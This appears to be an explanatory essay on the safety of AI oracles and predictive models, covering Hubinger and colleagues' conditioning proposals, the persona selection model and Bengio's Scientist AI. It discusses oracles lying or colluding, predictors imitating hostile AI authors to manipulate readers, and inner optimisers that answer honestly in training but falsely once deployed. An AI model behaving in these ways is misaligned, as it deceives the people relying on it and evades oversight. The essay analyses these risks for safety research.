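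Optimism would block this lie, because the charity would still use the ignorant oracle's 50% for site A. But when both oracles are honestly mistaken, the charity would always act on the more favourable forecast. Over a long list of sites, the one that looks best will often be one that an oracle has overrated. Hudson leaves the case of oracles with different information to later work.

Using two copies of one model would give both oracles the same knowledge, and Hudson expects the problem to be smaller in that case. But two identical reports always score zero, whether or not they are true, so a copy that expects the other to match its report has no incentive to choose an honest report over a dishonest one. The proof requires each copy to treat the other's report as fixed when it considers changing its own, and a good score in training doesn't show that a model reasons this way.

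These schemes also rely on the oracles reaching an equilibrium. Hudson points out that honest reporting by every oracle is always an equilibrium, so the oracles don't have to solve a hard problem to find one. That doesn't show that training will lead them there, and while they disagree, the decision maker may choose badly.

Collusion is harder for the oracles here than under ordinary scoring, since no agreement can raise both their scores. But if both want something besides the score, competition does little to stop them. Suppose each would benefit in some other way if the charity drilled at site B. They can both report 20% for A and score zero, the same as if both had been honest. The only deterrent is that either could gain 0.223 by breaking the agreement, and a benefit worth more than that to each of them would be enough to make them keep it.

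## Asking for text from a hypothetical world

A counterfactual oracle can supply a research paper or a detailed plan only if somebody is prepared to write the real one after each erasure. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose a way to request documents that nobody will write.

This approach starts with a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet. The user describes a situation in which the likely text is also useful, and the model continues from there. For example, the user might supply the title, authors and date of a finished paper on a problem that is still unsolved. Nobody scores the answer, so getting a useful one depends on the description.

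### How a description works as a request

Small changes to the description can greatly change what the model writes. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". (Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend.) The model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, which is a sensible prediction of what most documents with that title would contain. When the researchers added the words "ARC Technical Report", after a research group that works on alignment, the model wrote an introduction to a supposed full solution. They point out that although the document was presented as a solution, they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt at one.

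This limit applies to every request of this kind. The researchers compare a model's training data to a camera's output, because the model learns only from what people put on the internet and what its developers collect. A user can describe what the camera would show, such as a news report that a company has cured a disease, but can't stipulate that the company really has cured it. Bengio and colleagues later proposed separating claims from facts in the training data, partly to remove this limit.

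The model also treats the description as evidence about the world, not as a change made from outside. Evidence about a later event changes the probabilities of earlier ones. If we learn that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. Similarly, the existence of a brilliant paper is evidence about who wrote it.

### Who wrote the text?

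The main danger that Hubinger and colleagues identify follows from this inference:

1. The user describes a text that is better than people usually produce.
2. The model has to allow for every way such a text could have come to exist, including that an AI system wrote it.
3. The better the text, the more probable an AI author becomes, at least once AI systems can outperform people at the task.
4. The model continues the text as its probable author would.
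5. If that author is an AI with hostile aims, the continuation may be something designed to manipulate whoever reads it.

One example is a record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been people, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a computer.

A calculation shows how quickly the inference can take over. Suppose, for illustration, that a person and an AI are equally likely to have written a certain kind of document, and that a document this good is ten times likelier to come from an AI. The odds move from 1:1 to 10:1, so the probability of an AI author is 10/11, or 0.91. Other starting points give these results:

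| Chance of an AI author before considering quality | Text 10 times likelier from an AI | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

We move down the table as AI systems write more of the internet, and to the right as they become better than people at a task or as users ask for more impressive work.

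An AI author would not necessarily be hostile. If one in ten of the AIs that might have written the document would be hostile, a probability of 0.91 for an AI author means about a 9% chance of hostile text. Nobody knows the real share. The researchers conclude that the safety of predicting text from the future depends on whether future AIs will mostly be safe, so without some remedy, the method works only when people need it least.

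For the problem to arise, the model only has to represent the possibility that hostile superintelligences exist. It doesn't have to be superintelligent itself or to have read anything written by one. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. Taking that researcher's advice would be unwise, although a human's imitation would be much less dangerous than the real thing.

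GPT-3.5 showed a hint of the inference. It wrote an ordinary article about the future of AI and ended it with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." When the question of authorship came at the start of the article instead, the model gave the name Sophia. One explanation is that the article's style had raised the probability of an AI author. But OpenAI had fine-tuned this model, which may have made it more likely to mention AI, and two completions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

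### A message from a later AI

A participant in the 2019 online discussion of oracles had already raised a version of this danger. Suppose people ask a counterfactual oracle for the report that a committee would write over the coming year if nobody read the oracle's answer. If a hostile AI emerged during that year, it could write the report itself, and an accurate oracle would deliver the AI's message to people in the present.

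Erasures give no protection here, because the message comes from the world where the erasure happened. But the hostile AI would have to spend effort influencing a world other than its own, since nobody in its own world reads the oracle's answer. Whether it would do this depends on how it makes decisions. The participant first concluded that nobody should use an oracle that gives long answers, then accepted a reply that this was too strong. If a hostile AI is improbable enough, such an oracle might still be the best option.

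Hubinger and colleagues find another problem with hiding the answer. Other AI systems in the predicted world might work out what the model would have said and act on it, so the answer could affect events even if no person read it. They conclude that the description should rule out powerful AI systems altogether, not just the model's own influence.

### Describing a world without advanced AI

The user can try describing a world in which an AI is unlikely to have written the text, such as the world next month, before anyone has had time to build a dangerous system. But if the user asks for a full solution to a hard problem, finding one within a month would be so surprising that an AI author might become more probable.

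The user could instead describe an event that delays AI, such as a solar flare, a collapse in funding or a disaster that destroys the factories that make advanced chips. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough researchers alive to continue their work for decades. These events only have to be plausible enough for the model to predict what would follow.

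These descriptions lower the chance that someone builds a hostile AI later, but they can't rule out one that already exists. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile superintelligence that already exists and would make the world match whatever the user describes. The chance that it is behind the described events then depends on how likely those events are without it:

| Chance of the described events without a hostile AI | Chance that a hostile AI is behind them |
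|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

A user therefore can't make the method safe by adding more unlikely events that would stop AI development. The table pessimistically assumes that the hostile AI would certainly produce these particular events. If it would do so only one time in a hundred, the 50% in the third row falls to 1%. The probabilities are also the model's, not the user's. A user who thinks nuclear war is fairly likely may not realise that the model, which could be much better at predicting international politics, assigns it almost no probability.

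Developers can lower the starting probability by training a model only on text from before advanced AI existed, but they then lose much of the available data and can't ask about the future. If they keep the recent data and ask about a different past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020, the training data contains ample evidence that no such war took place. The model may then continue the text as fiction or as the result of some deception.

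Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict any. But if some AI-written text remained, the data would no longer support that lesson. Even a perfect filter would let through text that an AI had persuaded people to write.

Another approach accepts an AI as the text's author and tries to make that AI friendly by describing a world where every major company builds its systems by some safe method. The user must know of such a method to describe it, which raises the question of why nobody simply uses it. The researchers answer that the described world can have more cooperation and testing than the real one. They still see the approach mainly as a second line of defence, because they don't think anyone yet knows how to align powerful AI agents.

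### Asking for work that people could have done

The remedy that keeps the hypothetical world most believable is to ask for less impressive work. A capable research team could plausibly produce a good month's work without an AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the system imitate one researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. A continuous series of that person's best days could be very useful, even though no single day's work would be surprising.

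"Conditioning Predictive Models" puts the upper limit of this method at what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions over a reasonable period, perhaps five years. Text of higher quality than that is almost proof of an AI author, whatever else the description includes. The method therefore can't draw out everything a strongly superhuman model can do.

Users should also avoid asking for more than the model can deliver. If the model can write only a competent paper, asking for a historic breakthrough makes an AI author more likely without improving the paper. The researchers suggest preparing descriptions that range from ordinary to very unlikely, and working through them until the results stop improving. This seems the most practical of their proposals because it doesn't require estimating how many AIs are hostile. However, someone must be able to judge the quality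 of the results, which is difficult for the advanced research that people most want.

The limit also depends on everyone's restraint, because writing a reckless description takes almost no effort once a model exists. A member of a careful team might ask the model for share prices in the year she plans to retire, and a rival company with a similar model might ask for the breakthrough.

The user could also ask the model how to write the description. Human researchers are more likely to write advice on that narrower subject than a complete solution to alignment, so the predicted author is less likely to be an AI. But the user still needs some reason to believe that the advice predicts what a person would write.

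### Splitting the task

A large project might be safer if it is split into many small predictions. Suppose a project has three stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success without a hostile AI. If the user adds each stage's result to the next description, the last description includes three successes, with a combined chance of 1 in 1,000. By the table above, a hostile AI is then as likely an explanation as any other. If the stages don't depend on each other and the user asks for them separately, each carries a 1% risk, or about 3% in total if the risks are independent.

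The saving applies only to work that people can do in parallel. Much research has to be done in sequence, because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Letting the model see its earlier output also makes it more likely to continue the text as an AI would, since an AI wrote that part.

Making many requests raises the chance that at least one produces hostile text. If each request has an independent probability p of doing so, the user should expect one hostile text in about 1/p requests. At 1%, the chance of at least one in 100 requests is 63%. The risk grows more slowly if the requests share a source of uncertainty. For example, the model's knowledge of technology might be enough to establish whether hostile AIs are common, even though the user doesn't know. Then either nearly all the texts would be hostile or nearly none would, and asking again would add little danger.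 The user can't easily tell whether the risks are independent or shared.

### Making the circumstances hard to doubt

A description can also fail because the model continues it as something other than a real document. A text titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could be a serious book or an April Fools' joke. The user can add evidence that a joke would be unlikely to have, such as detailed reviews, reliable news coverage and cryptographically signed endorsements.

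Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that developers label each training document with its date and web address. A user could then request a document from a particular research site and future date. For this to work, the developers must never put false labels in the training data, or the model would learn that labels can be wrong.

A future date alone may not be enough, because a model trained only on past text may never predict the future at all. In informal tests, a version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles authentic if they were dated before 2022 and inauthentic if they were dated later. Its judgments were unreliable, since it also accepted an article about snow in New York dated July. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. If a user asked such a model for a paper from 2050, it would produce a present-day writer's idea of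 one.

Adding detail to the description helps only if the detail is more likely under the intended explanation than under the alternatives. A signed endorsement of a solution is good evidence that the solution isn't a joke, but poor evidence that it wasn't written by an AI clever enough to convince experts of a false one. Each added detail also makes the whole description slightly less likely to arise without such an AI.

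An implausible description may also be recognizable as a prompt that someone wrote to get a prediction from a model. The training data contains many such prompts, so the model might just write more of the prompt. The researchers expect companies to solve this problem for commercial reasons, because a model that does this is useless.

They are less hopeful about the related case where a model gives some probability to its data coming from a simulation, perhaps one that a future AI runs to influence the model's predictions. Anything the user describes could also happen in the simulation, so no description rules it out. They think solving this requires training that ties the model to one physical source of data, and tools for checking what the model has learned.

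### Whether a language model is a predictor

All these remedies assume that the system is a predictor and that changing the description changes what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues list several other things a language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent that predicts well in training only so it can pursue another goal later.

There are two main arguments for expecting training on fixed text to produce a predictor. The first is that prediction is a simple goal to specify for a system that already has a good model of the world, whereas a goal such as satisfying human preferences is complicated. Training is therefore less likely to settle on some simpler goal that happens to produce the same behaviour. The second is that training rewards each prediction separately, which gives the model no direct reason to plan ahead.

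The argument from simplicity is the weaker of the two. A predictor also has to represent which documents would have entered its training data, and this isn't obviously simpler than representing how people rate answers. The argument about planning also has a gap. A model that predicts people must be able to predict planners, so it contains something that can plan, which later training could put to other uses.

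In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) says that events have supported the original argument. At the start of 2024 he estimated a 5–10% chance of a catastrophic problem from training on prediction alone. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, because much larger models had still turned out to be predictors. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, though they concern a claim that larger models could have refuted.

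In the discussion of Hubinger's post, a critic agreed that training on prediction gives a predictor but doubted that this helps for long. The critic argued that many users would immediately ask it to predict what an intelligent agent would do to achieve some goal, which would bring back all the usual worries about agents. Hubinger and colleagues had made much the same point about authorship in 2023. Confirming that a system is a predictor doesn't make its answers safe to follow, because their safety also depends on whom it is predicting.

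### Fine-tuning as a kind of description

Few people use a model that has only learned to continue text. Developers usually fine-tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The resulting model may still be a predictor that behaves as if a fixed description came before every request, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If so, the remedies above still apply, and developers can choose rewards as carefully as they would choose a prompt. If RLHF instead produces an agent with its own goal, changing the description won't stop it from pursuing that goal.

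A mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues gives the hypothesis some support. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The best possible result gives each answer x the probability

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where p₀ is the original model's probability and r is the reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

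Suppose the original model gives careful answers 10% of the time and careless ones 90% of the time, and raters approve of 90% of the careful answers and 10% of the careless ones. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate and the penalty weight β is 1, training multiplies each probability by its approval rate. Both products are 0.09, so half the new answers are careful. Careful answers also make up half of the original model's answers that raters would approve, so training has the same effect as conditioning on approval. With β at ½, the share rises to 90%. Without any penalty, the trained model gives only the answers with the highest reward.

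Real training doesn't always reach this result. Conditioning on approval would keep a hundred equally good answers in their original proportions, but models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning often produce only one or a few of them. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a sign that there may be other, more serious differences between fine-tuning and conditioning.

They also describe how RLHF could turn a predictor into an agent. A model that predicts a helpful person has to represent how that person pursues goals. Training might keep this part and discard the rest, which no longer earns reward. Developers can resist this by mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training. RLHF could also produce an agent if the description it implies of what to predict is very complicated. Training might then more easily find an agent with a simple goal that works out for itself what earns reward.

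Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which description they have chosen. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The researchers advised against training a model to act as an AI at all, because of the problem of authorship. Developers of commercial assistants have generally done the opposite, partly because a model will claim to be a person if it is predicting one. The researchers acknowledged in 2023 that this is a good reason.

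### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the closely related view that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

Models can infer an author's character or century from a few clues, which explains some otherwise puzzling experiments. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Training on the same answers did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Insecure code is evidence of a malicious author only when nobody asked for it. In another experiment, training on old-fashioned names for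 birds led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. A model that makes such inferences might well infer from excellent work that the author is an AI.

Studies of the models' internal activity support the same view. Researchers have found patterns that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery, and both prompts and further training can change a model's behaviour by shifting these patterns. Marks and colleagues take this to suggest that further training works like conditioning. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotional content in a model's internal activity as well before fine-tuning as after it, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) concludes that experiments have strengthened the view that models are simulators, with the assistant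 as a privileged role.

The experiments on behaviour are better evidence than the finding that the same internal patterns appear before and after fine-tuning. That finding shows that the model reuses what it has learned, but an agent that grew out of a predictor would probably reuse it too. Marks and colleagues add that the reused patterns may be the easiest to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are. They are also unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains a model's behaviour, and whether a model could have goals that come from outside that character.

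Models trained heavily by reinforcement learning are the hardest case. Hubinger thinks that a relatively small amount of such training draws out a character the model could already simulate, and in late 2025 he believed that this still described most current systems. But he thinks that long training on tasks such as running a company, where a system does better by acquiring resources and staying in operation, could eventually create a coherent agent with long-term goals. He had earlier put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the character can already drift unpredictably, because reinforcement learning now uses at least as much computing power as the original training, on very different data. The LessWrong discussion of the persona selection model treats the effect of further reinforcement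 learning as an open question.

Hubinger also sees a danger in models that remain collections of characters. Rewarding a model for difficult work favours characters who could do that work. While models are weak, these may be AIs from fiction, whose misbehaviour is theatrical and easy to notice. As models become stronger, training may favour the model's prediction of how a real superintelligence would behave, and a hostile version of that character would hide its aims much better. The reward then has the same effect as a user's description of an impossibly good paper, even though no user has written one.

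A critic in the same discussion replied that the original training data contains almost nothing written by a misaligned superintelligence, so a model's imitation of one would more likely be incoherent than brilliant. Hubinger agreed that obtaining a literal prediction of a superintelligence would take a great deal of optimisation, but expected developers to apply that much. He also expected the characters a model imitates to change gradually as capabilities rose. The experiments on insecure code can't settle this disagreement, because the characters they brought out were easy to recognise.

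## Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

A language model trained to continue human text may take on the aims of the author it predicts. A careful description lowers that risk without changing the model. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposes changing the training instead. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop a design called Scientist AI, whose core is a predictor that only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

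In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues compare this predictor to the laws of physics: gravity pulls an apple down no matter who is sleeping under the tree. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act, and they aim to build a highly intelligent system with minimal goals and means to act. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested" and argue mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

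### From a claim to a probability

Suppose a saver asks how likely her bank is to fail this year, and the sources include a press release in which the bank claims to have ample reserves. An ordinary language model learns to imitate such text, and it doesn't reliably separate what someone has claimed from what is true. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that putting a false statement before factual questions lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, from 79.4% to 22.4%. Adding a true statement also lowered accuracy, but by less. The experiment changed the prompt, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't test a remedy that changes the training data.

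In Scientist AI, software first rewrites every source as a record that is certainly true, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Most text becomes a "communication act", a record of who said what, where and when. For example, "The bank's press office stated on 3 March that the bank has ample reserves" is true even if the reserves are nearly gone. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements appear in the data as plain facts.

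In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, a page by the Flat Earth Society is rewritten as a record that the society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The predictor still has to judge whether the claim is true. They add that flooding the internet with flat-Earth text would push an ordinary model towards the error, while a model trained on these records would only learn more about the people who write such text.

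The predictor then learns to explain the records. Whenever it explains why someone claimed X, it must also estimate the probability that X is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a prior belief on all the data. The prior favours explanations that can be described briefly.

A press release is weak evidence under this method. Suppose the predictor starts with a 10% chance that the bank lacks reserves. The press office would claim ample reserves 99% of the time if it had them and 90% of the time if it didn't. After the claim, the chance that reserves are lacking is

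(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.2%.

A hundred more statements from the same office would add little, because a policy of always sounding confident explains them all.

To answer the saver's question, the predictor can give a direct estimate or use a second network, the Explainer, which proposes statements that bear on the answer, such as "The bank lacks reserves". Suppose the predictor gives this statement a 9.2% chance of being true, and puts the chance of failure at 20% if it is true and 0.2% if it is false. The combined estimate is then 0.092 × 20% + 0.908 × 0.2%, or about 2%. The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the predictor evaluates every statement it proposes.

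The saver has to ask what will happen to the bank. If she asked what the press office would say about the bank's prospects, an accurate predictor would give her the press office's answer.

### Treating the answer as an action

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the system releases nothing. Publishing a forecast could raise that chance by frightening savers into withdrawing their money. The predictor therefore has to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training must not teach it to choose answers for those effects.

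Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating a released answer as an intervention. If we saw the system publish a 40% chance that the bank would fail, we would take that as evidence of bad news in the records. If someone outside the system sets the published figure to 40%, the figure is not evidence about the records and can affect the bank only through people's reactions. They therefore require that an intervention on the answer change the predictor's estimates about the future but not its estimates about the past.

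The surrounding code can then ask how likely the bank is to fail if the system releases the figure q, and look for a self-consistent answer, which satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor, y is the bank's failure and x is the context of the question. If the predictor's estimate is 2% + q/2, for example, the answer is 4%. If several figures qualify, the code chooses between them by its written criteria. No training signal passes back to the predictor through the released figure.

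Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem. The training data can't show how people react to a predictor nobody has deployed yet. Bengio and colleagues assume that the same mechanisms produce past and future events, so the predictor could learn from how savers responded to credit ratings or newspaper reports. That assumption is reasonable for small changes, but savers might respond quite differently to a forecast from a system with a reputation for never being wrong.

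### The harm check

Before releasing 4%, the code asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. People choose the harm in advance. Here it is the failure of the bank. The code compares the two probabilities in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold α. With α at 0.5, the rule gives these results:

| Chance of harm with no answer | Chance of harm with the answer | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
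|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 0.23 | Release |
| 2% | 4% | 0.71 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |

The system has an accurate forecast, but the saver doesn't get it because publishing it would double the bank's chance of failing. The last row shows a weakness of measuring risk in log-odds. A log-odds limit can allow an answer that adds ten percentage points to a large risk while blocking one that adds two points to a small risk. Designers could add a separate limit on the rise in percentage points.

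Answers that pass individually may also do harm together. If ten answers each raised the log-odds of failure by 0.23 and their effects added up, the probability would rise from 2% to about 17%. Bengio and colleagues say that even with a perfectly honest predictor, developers must separately check or assume that the whole series of released answers stays within an overall limit, called A_safe. They suggest giving the system a risk budget to divide among its answers but leave the details to later work.

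The check also assumes that refusing to answer is safe. If savers noticed that the system answered questions about sound banks but refused questions about troubled ones, a refusal could start a bank run. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where withholding an answer is risky need their own analysis.

### What consequence-invariance forbids

Consequence-invariance requires that training never select a predictor for the effects its deployed answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues apply it to the training objective, each update of the network and the choice between saved versions. It covers effects that developers observe, predict or merely want.

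If the developers of the crowdfunding oracle described earlier kept whichever version had the best record on published forecasts, they would unintentionally keep a dishonest one. Consequence-invariance rules out this comparison but allows them to compare the versions on a fixed set of data that neither could have influenced.

Under this rule, developers can still penalise a predictor in training for misjudging what an action would cause, but not because its answer caused something unwelcome. Once the results of published forecasts are known, developers can add those results as ordinary records to the data for a later training run.

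The formal definition uses symmetry. Suppose a fair coin toss next year will decide between two futures. Swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" changes nothing that past data could reveal. Let σ be a swap of this kind, and let σQ be the predictor Q with its answers relabelled to match. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap,

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability that one training step turns the predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ. A process that favoured predictors whose answers made heads more likely would treat Q and σQ differently, and so break the rule.

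A predictor that obeys the symmetry could still steer outcomes in some ways. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number starts at zero and rises or falls with whatever probability the system announces. The predictor couldn't hold the number near +10, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. It could hold the number near zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The requirement also applies only to the training process, and the finished predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary errors. Bengio and colleagues add that outsiders would struggle to verify the requirement by testing a system's answers, so developers would have to build it into the training objective.

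People can influence what gets trained in ways that a rule about the training algorithm doesn't cover. Developers who see a deployed predictor do badly may change the data or the network's design before the next run, and investors may stop funding the company that built it. Over many runs, these decisions could favour predictors whose answers have convenient effects, much as market competition could in Hudson's account. Bengio and colleagues require the prior and the data to be neutral, but their analysis doesn't cover deliberate tampering with either.

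The rule also makes a predictor slow to adapt when the world changes, because it can't learn from its deployed forecasts until the next training run. Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor start from a randomly initialized network instead of an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. Developers would then have to repeat the most expensive stage of training on rewritten data.

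### The safety bound

If training reached the exact posterior, and the harm check was adequate for it, the system would be safe by assumption. Real training stops short of that, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor on the way. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with the harm check in place, deploying it would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A_safe compared with never answering. Their theorem says that at every step of training

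P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the most that training multiplies that share in any band.

Some invented figures show how the factors combine:

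| Training loss | Dangerous before training, per million | Dangerous after training, per million | Chance that training ends in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Medium | 2 | 20 | 30% |
| Low | 1 | 50 | 60% |

R_shell is the largest share before training, 2 in a million. C_bad is the largest multiplication, 50, which occurs in the low band. The bound is their product, 100 in a million. The true probability in this example is the average of the third column weighted by the fourth, about 36 in a million. The bound holds in general because no band's share can exceed C_bad × R_shell after training, so an average over the bands can't exceed it either.

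Nobody has measured either factor, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. If C_bad were 500,000 in the example, the bound would be 1, which gives no assurance because no probability can exceed 1.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of an earlier bound by Bengio and collaborators, asks whether anyone can enforce the condition behind such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee was meant to establish. The same question applies here, since the theorem assumes that training doesn't greatly multiply the dangerous share. Consequence-invariance is a good reason to expect a small C_bad because it removes the most obvious signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, but it doesn't determine C_bad's value. Training might happen to favour some other feature that dangerous predictors have in common, and Bengio and colleagues accept that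 only evidence can show how strong such accidental links are.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument that R_shell is small starts from the fact that complicated goals are hard to achieve by chance. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor would need to make a similarly long series of well-chosen errors to steer people towards a disaster.

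Rarity alone proves little, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks. Training still finds them because the loss falls as the network's predictions improve. The Go argument therefore works only if no comparable signal leads training toward dangerous predictors.

Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to a predictor that vets the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users might require the predictor to approve 100 harmful replies for each. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues present this figure as a rough guide to scale and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

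Independence is very unlikely, because one network judges all the replies with the same settings. If one predictor in 1,000 had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless, it could approve nearly all the harmful replies for the same reason. The dangerous share would then be about 10⁻³. A predictor with this blind spot would count as dangerous even though it had no aim, because the definition depends only on the harm it would allow.

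An appendix to the paper uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. Suppose a predictor's errors can point in 10,000 directions, of which 100 matter for the harm, and the predictor is dangerous if at least 5% of its total squared error lies in those 100. If all directions are equally likely, the average share is 1%, and by the appendix's formula the chance of reaching 5% is below one in 10⁸⁹.

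That figure depends on errors being spread evenly. Some changes to a network barely affect its training loss, so large errors can build up in those directions. If questions about harm are a tiny part of the training, mistakes on them add little to the loss, and errors may build up in exactly the directions that are harmful. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and require training to give enough weight to questions about safety.

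The harm check may also fail at high levels of loss, because an almost untrained predictor might give harm the same probability whatever the system does. The code would then find no rise in log-odds and never withhold anything. Such a predictor's forecasts would be too uninformative to do much damage, but if developers used the same comparison to vet a chatbot's replies, every reply would pass. R_shell is the largest share in any band, so one band full of such predictors could make the simple bound useless, even though nobody would deploy them. The appendix has a finer bound that avoids this by weighting each band by the chance that training ends there.

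Researchers can't find out how common dangerous predictors are at low levels of loss by generating networks at random, because a random network is practically never accurate. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics to explore these levels of loss, and having testers search for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

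### Whether an aim could arise inside the network

An inner optimiser is a part of a trained network that searches for ways to achieve some goal, though nobody put it there. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* includes the argument that the best predictor will probably be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their results, because such systems can handle a wider range of problems than a set of fixed rules. A reply in the same discussion is that developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extending it to new ones, which doesn't involve choosing among results.

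The reply describes the training correctly, but it doesn't show what the training will produce. Any network that predicts what planners will do contains something that can plan. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward the network for using that ability to choose its answers, but the network could still come to do so by accident, without anyone noticing.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound doesn't depend on how an inner optimiser arises. To cause major harm, the optimiser would have to give coordinated false answers to many safety questions, and predictors that do this should be rare in every band. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. But the code may include a history of earlier questions in the context of a new one, and a plan could continue through it.

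An inner optimiser that answered honestly in training but falsely in a few real situations would be the hardest to exclude, because its training loss would be almost the same as an honest predictor's. The argument also covers only harms that need many errors. If a single mistaken approval let someone release a dangerous virus, the dangerous predictors would no longer have to coordinate.

Such an optimiser would need a way to tell training from use. LawZero's research page describes a relevant experiment. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been affected. All the models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they could also distinguish random noise from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the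 network. Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent without examples.

The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to detect that it was in training. The results make this more plausible, but they don't show that any model changes its behavior after detecting training, and the experiment used ordinary language models. The safety paper already cites this experiment, so it isn't a later test of the theory. LawZero's page lists no trained Scientist AI predictor and no measurement of C_bad or R_shell, but it also omits the safety paper, so it may be incomplete.

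### Subjects with few verified facts

Many statements in mathematics and physics can go into the data as plain facts, but very few about history, politics or people's intentions can. A predictor might therefore learn what the factual form means in physics and misapply it in other subjects. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio agreed that for most topics of interest the data contains only what people have said.

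His answer is to make the predictor always give a probability for the claim behind a statement, so that it practises the factual form on every subject, including those with no verified facts. Bengio and colleagues also expect facts to be the simplest explanation of what people say. The fact that the Earth is round, for example, helps to explain ships' logs, flight times, photographs and thousands of textbooks. Without it, the predictor would need a separate explanation for each.

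But training a predictor on a question doesn't guarantee that it will interpret the question as people intend. In the factual form, it might learn to treat "the bank is sound" as "well-informed people would say that the bank is sound". The two meanings give different answers only when well-informed people are wrong, so most of the data fits both. Those are also the cases where an independent predictor would be most useful. Measurements that contradict well-informed opinion would help, but few exist for the questions used in the harm check, such as whether a forecast would start a bank run.

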